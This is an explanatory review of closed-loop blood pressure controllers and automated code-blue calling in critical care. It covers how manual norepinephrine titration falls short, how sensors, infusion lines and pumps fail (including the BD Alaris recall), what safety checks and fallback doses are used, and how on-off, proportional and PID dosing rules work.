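# Automated Code-Blue Calls and Closed-Loop Blood Pressure Control in Critical Care: What They Automate and How They Fail

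## What critical care teams do by hand and what machines take over

Closed-loop blood pressure control and automated code-blue calling automate two parts of emergency hospital care that people in most hospitals still do by hand. A closed-loop controller reads a patient's blood pressure, computes a dose of a drug that raises it, delivers the dose through a pump and repeats the cycle, without needing a clinician at each step. An automated code-blue system compares vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen with fixed limits, and calls the hospital's resuscitation team when one crosses its limit. Controllers are meant for operating rooms and intensive care units (ICUs), while automatic calls are meant for general wards, where a nurse looks after several patients and sees each only from time to time.

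### Pressure, flow and shock

Most controllers try to hold mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Baykuziyev, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, give the relation behind it:

MAP ≈ cardiac output × systemic vascular resistance

Cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute, and systemic vascular resistance is the resistance of the body's blood vessels to that flow. Multiplying the two gives only an approximate blood pressure because it leaves out the small pressure in the veins. Intravenous fluid can raise cardiac output because a fuller heart usually pumps more with each beat. A vasopressor mainly raises resistance by narrowing blood vessels. Norepinephrine (noradrenaline in British hospitals), the usual first choice, also raises cardiac output.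 According to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a 2026 review of early sepsis treatment, it squeezes blood out of the veins towards the heart and modestly strengthens the heartbeat.

Because MAP is the product of cardiac output and resistance, it can stay the same while blood flow falls. If cardiac output halves while resistance doubles, MAP does not change, but the organs get half the blood. Shock, the condition these drugs treat, is therefore a failure of flow rather than of pressure. *The Predictive Value of Clinical Signs to Identify Shock* defines it as life-threatening circulatory failure in which cells cannot use enough oxygen, and puts short-term mortality at 30 to 60%, depending on the cause. The patient may have lost blood or fluid, the heart may be failing, something may be blocking the circulation, or the vessels may have dilated, as they do in sepsis. Pressure can remain normal in the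 early stages of any of these, and in 2014 a European task force recommended that doctors stop requiring low pressure for the diagnosis.

Clinicians guide treatment by blood pressure anyway, partly because it is easy to measure continuously and partly because very low pressure does harm. When pressure drops, an organ's arteries widen to keep its blood flow steady, but below a certain limit flow falls along with pressure and the tissue runs short of oxygen. Yapps, Shin and colleagues (2017), in *Hypotension in ICU Patients Receiving Vasopressor Therapy*, cite classical experiments in healthy animals that put this limit at a MAP of about 65 mmHg for the brain. They also cite studies linking longer spells of low pressure to more organ injury, though sicker patients would have longer spells in any case. The usual starting target in septic shock is also a MAP of 65 mmHg.

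Too much vasopressor can strain the heart, disturb its rhythm, and tighten vessels so much that tissue gets less blood. *Norepinephrine in septic shock* reports that SEPSISPAM, a trial of a higher mean arterial pressure (MAP) target in septic shock, found no better survival overall, though possibly less kidney injury in patients with chronic high blood pressure. Some doctors distrust MAP altogether. One of the 18 Edinburgh consultants whom MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026) interviewed for *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness* asked, "If cerebrating and peeing but MAP is low, so what?"

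### The two jobs as people do them

Adjusting a drug step by step to its effect is called titration. In many ICUs, a doctor orders a target MAP and the bedside nurse operates the pump. How much nurses decide for themselves varies by country. *Nurse autonomy in the management of vasoactive drugs* (Nor, de Rosso and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses in the Australian and Swedish studies titrated on their own judgement within such a target, while two regional nursing councils in Brazil expected nurses to wait for a doctor's assessment before each change.

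The written rule can be very short. *Septic shock and the use of norepinephrine in an intermediate care unit* describes the one used at Danderyd Hospital in Sweden. Staff first gave 500 to 1,000 ml of fluid. If MAP did not rise above 65, they started norepinephrine at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. They raised the rate when MAP was below 65, up to a maximum of 0.2, and lowered it when MAP was above 70. An English hospital chart in *Peripheral Noradrenaline* (Simpson, Halliwell-Pickard and colleagues, 2023) has the nurse record blood pressure, heart rate and infusion rate every five minutes while MAP is under 65 and every fifteen minutes once it is over.

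Staff also have to notice when blood pressure stays on target only because the norepinephrine dose keeps rising. Under BSUH's *Noradrenaline* (2023), the ICU guideline of the Brighton and Sussex hospitals in England, nurses alert a senior doctor or the nurse in charge when the dose passes 0.2 or 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or doubles within six hours. Staff must also keep the infusion running without interruption. Norepinephrine has a short half-life, so a gap in the flow, even during a syringe change, can destabilise the patient, as Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults*.

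The manual job on a ward is to notice that a patient is getting worse and fetch help. Code blue is the call for a patient in or close to cardiac or respiratory arrest. At Ng Teng Fong General Hospital in Singapore, for example, every bed has a code-blue button, and pressing it brings two intensive care doctors, an ICU nurse, a medical registrar and a respiratory therapist (Lyu, Khan and colleagues, 2021, *In-hospital cardiac arrest incidence and outcomes in the era of COVID-19*). Because abnormal vital signs often precede an arrest, many hospitals also have a rapid response team, critical care staff who come to a deteriorating patient earlier. *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests* describes how the Austin Hospital in Melbourne ran a code-blue team for arrests and other sudden emergencies alongside a smaller medical emergency team that any member of staff could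 summon on preset criteria.

The call often comes late, and ignorance of the criteria explains only part of the delay. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six ward nurses in Ontario and reviewed earlier studies. In those studies, nurses feared a reprimand for an unnecessary call, felt they should reach the patient's own doctor first, or looked for firmer evidence when the change was subtle. Six interviews are too few to show how common these reasons are. A machine that places the call itself avoids these social obstacles, but a better thermometer or a louder alarm would not.

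### How far hand titration misses

Norepinephrine infusions in the ICU and operating room lie outside "predetermined target ranges" for about half of treatment time, according to Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*.

The figure comes from *Blood pressure variability in surgical and intensive care patients* (2019), an analysis of the records of 3,623 patients on vasopressors, 2,530 in operating rooms and 1,093 in intensive care. Mean arterial pressure was between 60 and 80 mmHg for 48.8% of treatment time, below 60 for 11.2% and above 80 for 40%. Retellings omit that the researchers chose the 60 to 80 band themselves, so a patient kept at 85 as the doctor ordered counts as off target. They also omit that nearly four fifths of the time outside the band was above it.

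The share of time patients spend in range depends heavily on how wide the range is. Yapps and colleagues counted anything from 60 to 100 mmHg as in range, and their patients spent a median of 91% of the time there in one hospital and 98% in another. "Half the time off target" is therefore a weak description of manual care, and studies that compare pressure with a stated target give a better one.

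In Edinburgh, MacKay and colleagues recorded pressure every minute in 66 ICU patients and compared it with each patient's ordered target, which was 65 mmHg for 80% of them. Most patients (83%) had at least one dip below target lasting five minutes or more. Yet the dips took up a median of only 3.3% of monitored time, and only one patient in five spent more than a tenth of the time below target. Patients who received vasopressors averaged 77.6 mmHg, though this includes some hours off the drug. *Mean arterial pressure in critically ill adults receiving vasopressors* (White, Quick and colleagues, 2025) also reported pressures above target. Across 26,519 patients in 12 Queensland ICUs, the average hourly MAP during vasopressor treatment ran from 72 to 75 mmHg, compared with the guideline target of 65. Hourly averages would hide short dips, but they don't explain why pressure ran 7 to 10 mmHg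 above that target.

White and colleagues suggest that clinicians may believe 70 to 75 is better, or that the surplus follows naturally from trying never to fall below 65. The second explanation fits how nurses work, because a nurse who cannot stand at the pump all hour leaves a margin. Hunter, Manias and Considine (2024) observed 14 nurse-patient pairs over 25 hours for *Nurse management of noradrenaline infusions in intensive care units*. The nurses consistently kept pressure above the target and charted it once an hour, although it fluctuated constantly.

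Manual dosing is also slow. The median gap between recorded dose changes in Yapps and colleagues' main dataset was 75 minutes. In 47% of ICU stays, the patient's MAP fell below 60 for at least 15 minutes at least once. When episodes close together were counted as one, 92% ended without a recorded dose increase that could explain the recovery. In a second, smaller dataset, two thirds of episodes ended this way. Some of those patients surely got fluid or an unrecorded dose change, and some recovered unaided, so the figure overstates neglect. Even so, doses followed pressure only loosely. A controller can therefore offer faster correction of low pressure and a smaller safety margin above the target. Preventing low pressure has the clearer medical rationale, but patients spend less time with low pressure than above the target.

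### A ladder of automation

Both manual jobs involve the same steps. Someone reads the monitor or takes the vital signs, judges whether the reading is real and what it means, decides what to do, changes the pump or presses the button, and then checks whether that helped. Machines can take over some of these steps and leave others to people, so systems fall into five levels according to which steps they take over.

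| Rung | Example | The machine's part | The staff's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Bedside monitor that sounds when MAP falls below 65 | Senses and compares with a limit | Judge, decide, act, check |
| Recommendation | Early warning score with a threshold for calling help | Turns several vital signs into one risk number and prompts a call | Take the vital signs, decide whether to call, call, check |
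| Automatic call | Automatic code-blue call | Compares vital signs with limits and summons the team | Take and confirm the vital signs, treat the patient, stand down a false call |
| Dosing after confirmation | Pump that waits for a clinician to accept each computed dose | Senses, computes and, once someone agrees, delivers | Accept or refuse each dose, check |
| Dosing under supervision | Norepinephrine controller | Senses, computes, delivers and repeats | Set the target, watch the signal, the dose and the patient, take over when needed |

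A better algorithm can make an alarm sound earlier without automating any more of the work. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program from Edwards Lifesciences described by Baykuziyev and colleagues, uses the shape of the pressure wave to calculate the likelihood that MAP will drop below 65 for at least a minute. It expresses this likelihood as a number from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the number exceeds 85. Yapps and colleagues built a simpler predictor from pressure trends. In its first test, it gave a median of 12 minutes' warning of a sustained episode, while a plain threshold alarm gave none. With both programs, the nurse is still responsible for everything after the alarm, and the 75-minute habit remains.

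An early warning score is one level more automated because it comes with an instruction to get help when the score reaches a certain number. The nurse can still decline, for all the reasons nurses gave in the studies that Fitzgerald and colleagues reviewed. The automatic call removes that decision, although in Singapore a nurse must still confirm that the vital signs are accurate before the system acts on them.

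A system's place on the ladder is only a rough guide to its danger. An automatic call goes out without anyone's approval, while a pump that waits for confirmation lets a clinician veto every dose, so in that narrow sense the call is more automated. The pump ranks higher here because it delivers a drug into the patient's bloodstream. A false code blue sends half a dozen people running to a patient who doesn't need them. A false low reading makes a norepinephrine controller raise the dose in a patient whose pressure was fine, and the controller keeps raising it until a safety limit or a person intervenes. Missed events reverse the comparison, because a controller that stops with a clear alarm hands the job back to a nearby nurse, while a call that never goes out may leave a ward patient alone.

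The drug pump and the telephone alert both turn a few measurements into an action within seconds or minutes, before anyone has worked out what is wrong. A simple controller may use only MAP, and one abnormal vital sign can be enough to set off a code blue. Neither system can distinguish bleeding from sepsis or, without extra checks, a collapsing patient from a faulty sensor. Both therefore depend on a person to catch their mistakes. That person now has less reason to look, and may follow the machine's output even when the patient's condition contradicts it (automation bias).

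### From nitroprusside to norepinephrine

The first controllers lowered blood pressure. In 1977, as Baykuziyev and colleagues recount, R. V. Jackson's group treated a patient whose dangerously high blood pressure had resisted other treatment. They connected a pressure sensor to an 8-bit microprocessor, which read the sensor every two seconds and adjusted an infusion of sodium nitroprusside, a drug that relaxes blood vessels. After six days, tablets were enough. Work on nitroprusside continued through the 1980s and into the early 1990s, but weak sensors and limited computing kept it in specialist units. Controllers that raise pressure then came into use in obstetrics, where spinal anaesthesia for caesarean section predictably lowers the mother's pressure and a machine could correct it with the vasopressor phenylephrine, guided by an ordinary arm cuff. The first randomised trial of automated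 norepinephrine control, in 2008, studied 39 patients with septic shock, and the controller's task was to wean them off the drug. A decade later, a group tested the vasopressor controller it was developing on 250 simulated cases (described in *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018*), and five more randomised trials followed between 2021 and 2024. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, count 215 patients across all six trials. Two of the five recent trials ran during surgery, and the other three ran in intensive care and followed each patient for two to four hours.

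## Getting a sound pressure reading in and the ordered dose out

A simple controller receives only one measurement from the patient, blood pressure, and can respond only by changing the speed of a pump. Both the measurement and the delivery of the drug can fail without obvious signs. If the reading is wrong, the controller calculates a dose for a pressure the patient doesn't have, and blocked tubing keeps even a correct dose from reaching the patient.

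### Arm cuff, finger cuff or arterial line

Felippe and colleagues compare three ways of measuring blood pressure as inputs for a controller. An arm cuff squeezes the arm and takes a reading as it deflates. A finger cuff measures pressure continuously from outside the body. An arterial line is a thin tube in an artery, usually at the wrist, connected by a column of salt water to a pressure sensor called a transducer.

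| Input | New reading | Typical faults | Effect on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm cuff | Every 1 to 5 minutes | Movement, shivering, slipped cuff, failed inflation | Doses on an old reading and misses short dips |
| Finger cuff | Every heartbeat, with pauses to recalibrate | Movement, poor blood flow to the finger, slow drift | Doses quickly, sometimes on a noisy or biased reading |
| Arterial line | Every heartbeat | Transducer at the wrong height, air bubbles, kinks, flushing | Doses quickly and steadily, but a wrong height biases every dose |

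By one estimate, the delay around the whole loop is two to four minutes with an arm cuff and 10 to 30 seconds with an arterial line. The same source says a change in the norepinephrine rate takes three to five minutes to act, so the arterial-line figure can't include the drug's full effect. A better sensor speeds up the dosing decision without making the drug act faster.

Arm cuffs were adequate for the early obstetric controllers because they could inflate every minute and the mothers were mostly healthy. One such system still had to stop in 7 of 60 patients, mainly because shivering spoiled the readings. A later system had a typical error of 4.4% when it gave each minute's dose as a quick injection, compared with 5.4% when it used a continuous infusion. Felippe and colleagues think the injections helped by keeping the drug synchronized with the readings. In ordinary surgery, cuff readings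 are further apart, typically three to five minutes according to the device maker Becton Dickinson (BD, 2026). BD was then advertising the alternative, a module that sends a finger-cuff waveform to ordinary bedside monitors.

A finger cuff shines light through the finger to track the volume of the artery, and changes its own pressure many times within each heartbeat to keep that volume constant. The pressure in the cuff then follows the pressure in the artery. This works only while enough blood pulses through the finger. Norepinephrine narrows the arteries of the hand along with the others, so the signal can fade as the dose rises, which happens in the sickest patients. If the reading then drifts low, the controller raises the dose, because the pressure number alone doesn't distinguish a fading signal from a patient who needs more drug. The higher dose narrows the arteries further and may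 make the reading worse.

### A good trace at the wrong height

An arterial line has none of these problems, but it depends on where someone has put the transducer. Water has weight, and a transducer below the level of the heart measures the blood pressure plus the weight of the extra column of water:

reading error in mmHg ≈ 0.74 × height error in cm

A transducer 10 cm too low reads about 7 mmHg high. This can happen simply because the transducer hangs on a pole and someone raises the bed. A controller set to 70 mmHg then holds the displayed pressure at 70 while the patient's actual pressure is near 63. The trace and the time in target look excellent, and an alarm set at 65 doesn't sound. If the transducer is 10 cm too high, the same controller holds the patient near 77 and gives more norepinephrine than the target requires.

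Rinehart, Desebbe and colleagues (2022), in *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, had staff move the transducer back to heart level during operations that required it, such as kidney and bowel surgery. Trial results can't show whether staff always position it correctly. Joosten, Alexander and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of closed-loop titration of norepinephrine infusion*, kept MAP within 5 mmHg of target for a median of 91.6% of the time in 20 patients. A height error of 7 cm would shift the reading by about 5 mmHg, as much as that whole margin, but the 91.6% figure would not change because the same monitor supplied both the controller's input and the trial's pressure data.

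A levelling error shifts the transducer reading by the same amount whether a nurse or a controller adjusts the dose, but it matters more under tight control. Nurses tend to run pressure above the target, by 7 to 10 mmHg in White and colleagues' Queensland data, and that margin happens to cover a 10 cm error. A controller that holds the reading tightly at 65 mmHg has no such margin, so the same error leaves the patient's true pressure at 58.

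### Bubbles, flushes and blood samples

An air bubble, a small clot or soft tubing damps the signal by absorbing part of each pulse before it reaches the transducer. The peaks then read too low and the troughs too high, and the clinician sees a rounded trace without its usual notch. A line can also resonate, which makes the peaks too tall and too sharp. In both cases the average changes much less than the extremes, which is a good reason to control MAP rather than systolic pressure, the peak of each beat. Rinehart and colleagues' controller held systolic pressure at 130 mmHg, so it was more exposed to these errors. A kink or a larger clot is worse because it also lowers the average reading, and the controller responds by giving more drug.

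Staff test for damping by briefly opening the line to a high-pressure bag of saline, then closing it again. The pressure trace should jump to a flat top, drop sharply and settle after one or two bounces. If it falls slowly, there is too much damping, and if it keeps bouncing, there is too little.

The flush test is a hazard to a controller that accepts every reading as real. While the flush valve is open, the transducer measures the pressure in the bag, around 300 mmHg, so the controller cuts the norepinephrine. Drawing a blood sample also produces false readings. The nurse turns a tap that shuts the transducer off from the artery, so the trace goes flat at whatever pressure the tap has trapped or falls towards zero, and then flushes the line. Joosten and colleagues' controller changed the pump rate a median of three times a minute, so a one-minute blood draw would cover about three dosing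 decisions. A clinician at the bedside would see immediately that the pressure wave had vanished while the heart tracing and the oxygen sensor's pulse continued.

Gaps in the signal are an ordinary part of care. In one 24-hour animal experiment, *Closed-loop regulation of arterial pressure after acute brain death*, the record has a gap where the researchers replaced the pressure transducer, and the infusion paused while they changed the syringe.

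Wild swings in a pressure trace can also come from a problem in the infusion pump. *Soundless Trouble* describes a 53-year-old woman with septic shock whose pressure swung between 90/50 and 200/140 within seconds. Staff suspected the arterial line, so they re-zeroed it and did the flush test, but the problem was in the pump.

### From the command to the vein

Before a new dose acts, the controller must send a command, the pump must accept it, the motor must turn and the fluid must travel down the tubing into a vein. The pump's acknowledgement confirms only that the pump has accepted the command.

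The best-documented failures in closed-loop norepinephrine control happened at the command step. In Joosten and colleagues' study, the system stopped eight times, in 6 of the 20 patients, because third-party software lost contact with the pump. An alarm sounded each time, and restarting took less than two minutes. The system ran for 64.6 hours in total, so it failed about once every eight hours. The principal investigator was in the room throughout only to watch the controller, an arrangement an ICU would not use.

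Later studies went better. Rinehart and colleagues used the same controller version and the same make of pump in 12 patients for a median of four hours each, and had no technical errors. In *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (2024), Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues used a different pump and saw no controller failures in 26 patients over two hours each. After roughly 100 hours without a stoppage across the two studies, the true rate could still be as high as one failure every 33 hours (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if failures occur at random). That rate would matter in septic shock, where patients can need norepinephrine for days.

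The tubing between the pump and the vein holds a small amount of fluid, called its dead volume. If this volume is 1 ml and contains no drug when the infusion starts, norepinephrine takes 6 minutes to reach the patient at 10 ml an hour and 30 minutes at 2 ml an hour. A controller that gets no response in that time keeps raising the dose. Once the drug fills the line, changing the pump speed changes the flow into the vein almost immediately, so the long delay occurs at the start. *Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019* describes an earlier simulation study in which a vasopressor controller still worked acceptably when the delay in the line varied.

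Dead volume causes trouble again when the next syringe holds the drug at a different concentration. In *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*, Cour, Bénet and colleagues (2016) followed 764 syringe changes in 118 patients in Lyon. Although linked pumps made each switch automatically, MAP rose or fell by more than a quarter within half an hour in 15% of the changes, and 53% of patients had at least one such episode. These episodes occurred in 9% of changes when the new syringe had the same concentration as the old one and in 51% when the concentration differed.

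Suppose the old syringe holds 0.5 mg/ml and runs at 4 ml an hour, and the new one holds 0.25 mg/ml. The pump doubles its speed to keep the dose constant, but the tubing is still full of the stronger solution. The patient gets twice the intended dose for the next seven and a half minutes, until that 1 ml has cleared. Cour and colleagues found this pattern, with pressure rising in 40 of the 43 episodes that followed a switch to a weaker solution. They suggest that pumps should allow for the dead volume in their calculations. A closed-loop controller without such an allowance would cut the rate as pressure rose, and then deliver too little drug once the weaker solution reached the patient.

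### Blocked lines and the Alaris recall

When the tubing is blocked, the pump keeps pushing, and pressure builds behind the blockage until it sets off an alarm. At low infusion rates this takes a long time. Meanwhile the patient's blood pressure falls, the controller orders more norepinephrine, and the pump accepts every order. The record shows a rising dose and falling blood pressure, as it would in worsening shock. When a nurse clears the blockage, the trapped drug enters the patient all at once.

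In 2025, BD told hospitals that its Alaris pump could miss its published limits with certain tubing sets, especially those with fine filters or valves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class. FDA's *Update on Alert* compares the manual's figures with new ones from BD's July and September letters. According to the manual, at rates below 1 ml an hour, the alarm would sound within 59 minutes of a blockage between pump and patient. With the filter sets, it could take 1 hour 57 minutes. At faster rates, the limit rose from 5 minutes to 8 minutes 25 seconds. The surge after clearing a blockage could reach 0.9 ml instead of 0.3 ml.

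FDA's recall database lists another letter in December 2025. In October 2026, BD replaced these performance figures after more testing found that some sets performed significantly worse than it had claimed. *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) reports that the deviations are most common at flow rates below 1 ml an hour. *FDA Early Alert* (2026) reports that the recall expanded two weeks later to ready-made kits that contain the tubing. Cardinal Health, which supplies the kits, told customers to correct them before further use.

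BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by 19 August 2026. However, the FDA warns that users may not recognise the pump as the cause when a patient's condition changes, so some cases may have gone unreported.

The strength of the norepinephrine solution determines whether it runs slowly enough to be at risk. For a 70 kg patient on 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the starting dose at Danderyd, the pump runs at 6.6 ml an hour with the 32 micrograms per ml solution that Coeckelenbergh and colleagues used. At 0.5 mg/ml, the median strength in Lyon, it would run at 0.42 ml an hour, well within the range where the Alaris sets did worst. A surge of 0.9 ml would then deliver about two hours' worth of drug at once. The Lyon unit avoided this by choosing a strength that kept the flow between 2 and 10 ml an hour, which was fast enough to start promptly and slow enough to limit syringe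 changes. Low flows need the same care under a controller, which may turn the pump down further than a nurse would. For clearing a blockage, the FDA advises first shutting off the flow to the patient and letting the pressure out of the tubing.

### Checking the data before dosing on it

Felippe and colleagues recommend several layers of checks between sensor and dose. The simplest is a plausibility test. A range check rejects a MAP of 280, which is almost certainly a flush. A slope check rejects a fall from 75 to 20 within a second, and a persistence rule makes the controller wait a few seconds before acting on any sudden change. But pressure does collapse within seconds when the heart stops, so these filters should block dosing but never the alarm.

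A signal-quality score rates the waveform itself, for instance by whether it still has a pulse. If the score falls below a set threshold, the controller can make smaller dose changes or stop adjusting the dose. Felippe and colleagues also want the score shown on the clinician's screen so that staff know when the controller is using poor data. These scores can't detect a transducer at the wrong height, because the waveform still looks normal. Detecting that error requires either checking the height whenever the patient or bed moves or taking a second measurement. An arm cuff that inflates occasionally can reveal a disagreement with the arterial line, but cuffs are imprecise enough that a gap of 7 mmHg could easily pass as normal.

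The controller also needs a rule for missing readings. Reusing the last reading is harmless for a few seconds but dangerous over several minutes. If the last reading was 60 and the target is 70, the controller keeps raising the dose to correct a shortfall that may no longer exist, and a rule that adds up past errors makes this worse. If the last reading was 70, the dose stays the same and the display still shows 70 even if the patient is bleeding. Hospital network delays can also make old readings look new, so each reading needs a time stamp that the controller checks.

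Limiting the size of each dose change leaves more time to catch an error when the other checks fail. The controller in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, the 2008 trial, changed the rate every seven minutes and by at most 20% without human oversight. A false low reading could still double the dose, but only after four steps, or 28 minutes. The same limit makes a patient who truly collapses wait just as long for a doubled dose.

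The usual safeguard for the link between devices is a heartbeat check, in which the controller and pump exchange a short signal at fixed intervals. If a signal fails to arrive, an alarm sounds and both devices switch to a fallback. Joosten and colleagues' system at least sounded its alarm. A silent loss of contact would have been much worse, because a pump can keep running at its last rate with nothing on the screen to show that the loop is open.

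### When stopping the drug is not safe

A norepinephrine pump can't fail safely by switching off, as many machines do, because even a short gap in the flow can destabilise the patient. Felippe and colleagues recommend an automatic move to a safe mode, but the dose for that mode still has to be decided.

Holding the last dose is better than stopping, but the fault may have already changed that dose. If a clot lowered the reading for two minutes before the quality check detected it, the controller will have spent those two minutes raising the rate. A better fallback is the average dose over several minutes ending before the signal went bad, with a loud alarm and a short limit on how long the machine may continue this way. The fallback should be lower if pressure was already well above target when the signal was last good. The fallback dose will not stay right for long, but it only has to last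 until someone arrives and takes over by hand.

The fallback dose also has to be stored in the pump, because a controller that has lost contact with the pump cannot send it commands.

If the pump has failed, only another pump will help. Joosten and colleagues connected a second norepinephrine pump to each patient and left it at a rate of zero, as did Rinehart and colleagues. Neither group needed it, so their studies don't show how well switching pumps works. Dead volume in the standby line can also delay the drug. If the line holds 1 ml of saline and the pump runs at 6 ml an hour, the first norepinephrine takes ten minutes to reach the patient. Filling the line with norepinephrine beforehand removes the delay, but anyone who then flushes the line gives the patient a sudden dose.

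## Setting the rule that turns pressure into a dose

Besides an accurate reading and a working pump, the controller needs a rule for how much drug to give at each pressure. Doctors tried the simplest rules on women having caesareans under spinal anaesthesia. Most of these systems control systolic pressure, and the target is the woman's baseline, which is her pressure before the anaesthetic.

### On or off

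An on-off rule works like a thermostat. In *Closed-loop feedback computer-controlled infusion of phenylephrine for maintaining blood pressure* (2007), the pump gave 100 micrograms of phenylephrine a minute whenever systolic pressure was at or below baseline, and stopped when pressure rose above baseline. A patient who needs 60 micrograms a minute therefore always gets too much or too little, and her pressure moves back and forth across the baseline. Pressure also keeps climbing for a while after the pump stops, because the last of the drug has not yet taken effect.

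Even so, 94.6% of readings fell within 20% of baseline. Seven of the 53 women had at least one reading below that range, and more than a third had one above it. These figures probably leave out the system's worst cases, because Felippe and colleagues report that it had to stop in 7 of 60 patients, which would leave the 53 the study describes.

Clinicians first applied the rule by hand. In *Prophylactic phenylephrine infusion for preventing hypotension during spinal anesthesia for cesarean delivery*, 26 women got phenylephrine at a fixed rate for three minutes, and then at the same rate whenever their blood pressure was below baseline. Six of them became hypotensive, compared with 21 of 24 women in the control group. But the control group got the drug only after pressure had dropped below 80% of baseline, the usual definition of hypotension in these studies, so the trial is better evidence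 for treating early than for switching a pump on and off.

### How to score a rule

"Within 20% of baseline" is a generous standard. For a baseline of 120 mmHg, it covers everything from 96 to 144. Engineers therefore also score each reading by its distance from the target:

performance error (%) = 100 × (measured pressure − target) ÷ target

The median absolute performance error (MDAPE) is the median size of this error, regardless of direction. The median performance error keeps the sign, so it shows whether pressure tends to run high or low. Wobble is the median distance of the errors from their own median and measures how much pressure swings around its usual level.

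Three invented series of ten readings show why one score isn't enough. The target is a MAP of 70 mmHg, and the accepted range is 65 to 75.

| Readings (mmHg) | Time in target | MDAPE | Wobble | Lowest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 ten times | 100% | 5.7% | 0% | 74 |
| 66 and 74 in turn, five times each | 100% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 66 |
| 70 nine times, then 40 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 40 |

Only wobble distinguishes the first patient, whose pressure is steady and slightly above target, from the second, whose pressure swings by 8 mmHg from one reading to the next. The third patient has the best MDAPE and wobble but is the only one in danger. Medians don't reflect anything that happens less than half the time, so a report also needs to state how low the pressure fell and how long it stayed low.

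Time in target can also exaggerate differences. In the 250-case simulation described in *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018*, the controller held MAP at 70.3 mmHg (standard deviation 2.6) in stable patients and 70.5 mmHg (standard deviation 3.2) in unstable ones. Although this difference is small, time within 5 mmHg of the target fell from 99.5% to 88.6%, because slightly wider swings put many readings just outside that range.

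### Dosing in proportion to the error

The obvious improvement on a thermostat is to let the pump run at speeds between zero and full. The Hong Kong group that built the on-off system used this formula, which Felippe and colleagues give:

rate = (10 − error in percent) × 3 ml per hour, limited to 0 to 60

The error is the performance error, so it is negative when pressure is low. For a woman with a baseline of 120 mmHg, the rule works out as follows:

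| Systolic pressure | Error | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 mmHg | +10% | (10 − 10) × 3 | 0 ml per hour |
| 120 mmHg | 0% | (10 − 0) × 3 | 30 ml per hour |
| 108 mmHg | −10% | (10 + 10) × 3 | 60 ml per hour |

The top rate delivers 100 micrograms a minute, the same as the on-off pump, and the rate stays there however far pressure falls below 108. At baseline the pump still runs at half speed, because the anaesthetic keeps lowering pressure.

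A proportional rule can leave the pressure settled away from its target. Suppose the woman needs 45 ml per hour to stay at 120. The formula gives 45 only when the error is −5%, so her pressure settles at 114. A woman who needs only 15 settles at 126. Multiplying the error by more than 3 would shrink this offset, but it would also make the pump change the dose more sharply in response to each reading.

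*Evaluating an advanced double intravenous vasopressor automated system to treat hypotension* (Tan, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) compared the proportional rule, run by a computer, with the on-off rule, run by hand. The proportional system held pressure more steadily and needed fewer interventions from the doctor. Because the trial changed both the rule and the operator, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the rule.

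The next trial, *Closed-loop feedback computer-controlled phenylephrine for maintenance of blood pressure during spinal anesthesia* (Ngan Kee, Tam and colleagues, 2017), kept the formula and changed only the delivery. It randomised 214 women to a continuous infusion or to a quick injection (a bolus) after each cuff reading. Each bolus contained the dose the infusion would have given in one minute. Boluses lowered MDAPE by about one percentage point.

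The infusion group also got more drug, which the researchers traced to the cuff. The cuff was set to start a reading every minute, but each reading took time to finish, and the pump kept running in the meantime. If 80 seconds pass between rate changes, the infusion delivers a third more than the one-minute dose a bolus would give. The gain was only about 1 mmHg at these pressures, and the researchers found no difference in cardiac output, nausea, vomiting or the babies' condition.

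### The three terms of a PID controller

A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller removes the offset by adding two terms to the proportional one. Sasaki, Kawada and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-controlled closed-loop norepinephrine infusion system for automated control of mean arterial pressure*, published the full rule for a norepinephrine controller that they tested in six beagles. Its core is:

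dose = Kp × (e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt)

Here the error *e* is the target minus the measured MAP, so it is positive when pressure is below target. ∫e dt is the sum of the error over time, and de/dt is how fast the error is changing. The constants Kp, Ki and Kd, called gains, set the strength of each term. In the beagles, Kp was 0.004 micrograms per kilogram per minute for each mmHg, Ki was 0.006 per second and Kd was 96 seconds.

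The proportional term responds to the current shortfall in pressure. If MAP is 10 mmHg below target, it sets a dose of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The term falls to zero at the target, so it cannot by itself keep a patient who still needs the drug at that pressure.

The integral term supplies that maintenance dose. Each minute spent 10 mmHg below target adds 0.014 micrograms per kilogram per minute to the dose, and that increase remains after the error is gone. The term stops growing only when pressure reaches the target. By then it has reached the dose this patient needs, which nobody had to know in advance.

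The derivative term responds to how fast pressure is changing. If pressure is falling by 6 mmHg a minute, the term adds 0.038 micrograms per kilogram per minute to the dose, even if pressure is still on target. If pressure is rising at that speed, it subtracts the same amount, which slows the approach to the target. It is also the term most sensitive to noise. The beagle controller updated its dose every two seconds, and without filtering, a false drop of 2 mmHg between two updates would have added 0.38. The controller's filter smoothed the signal, which cuts this to about 0.07.

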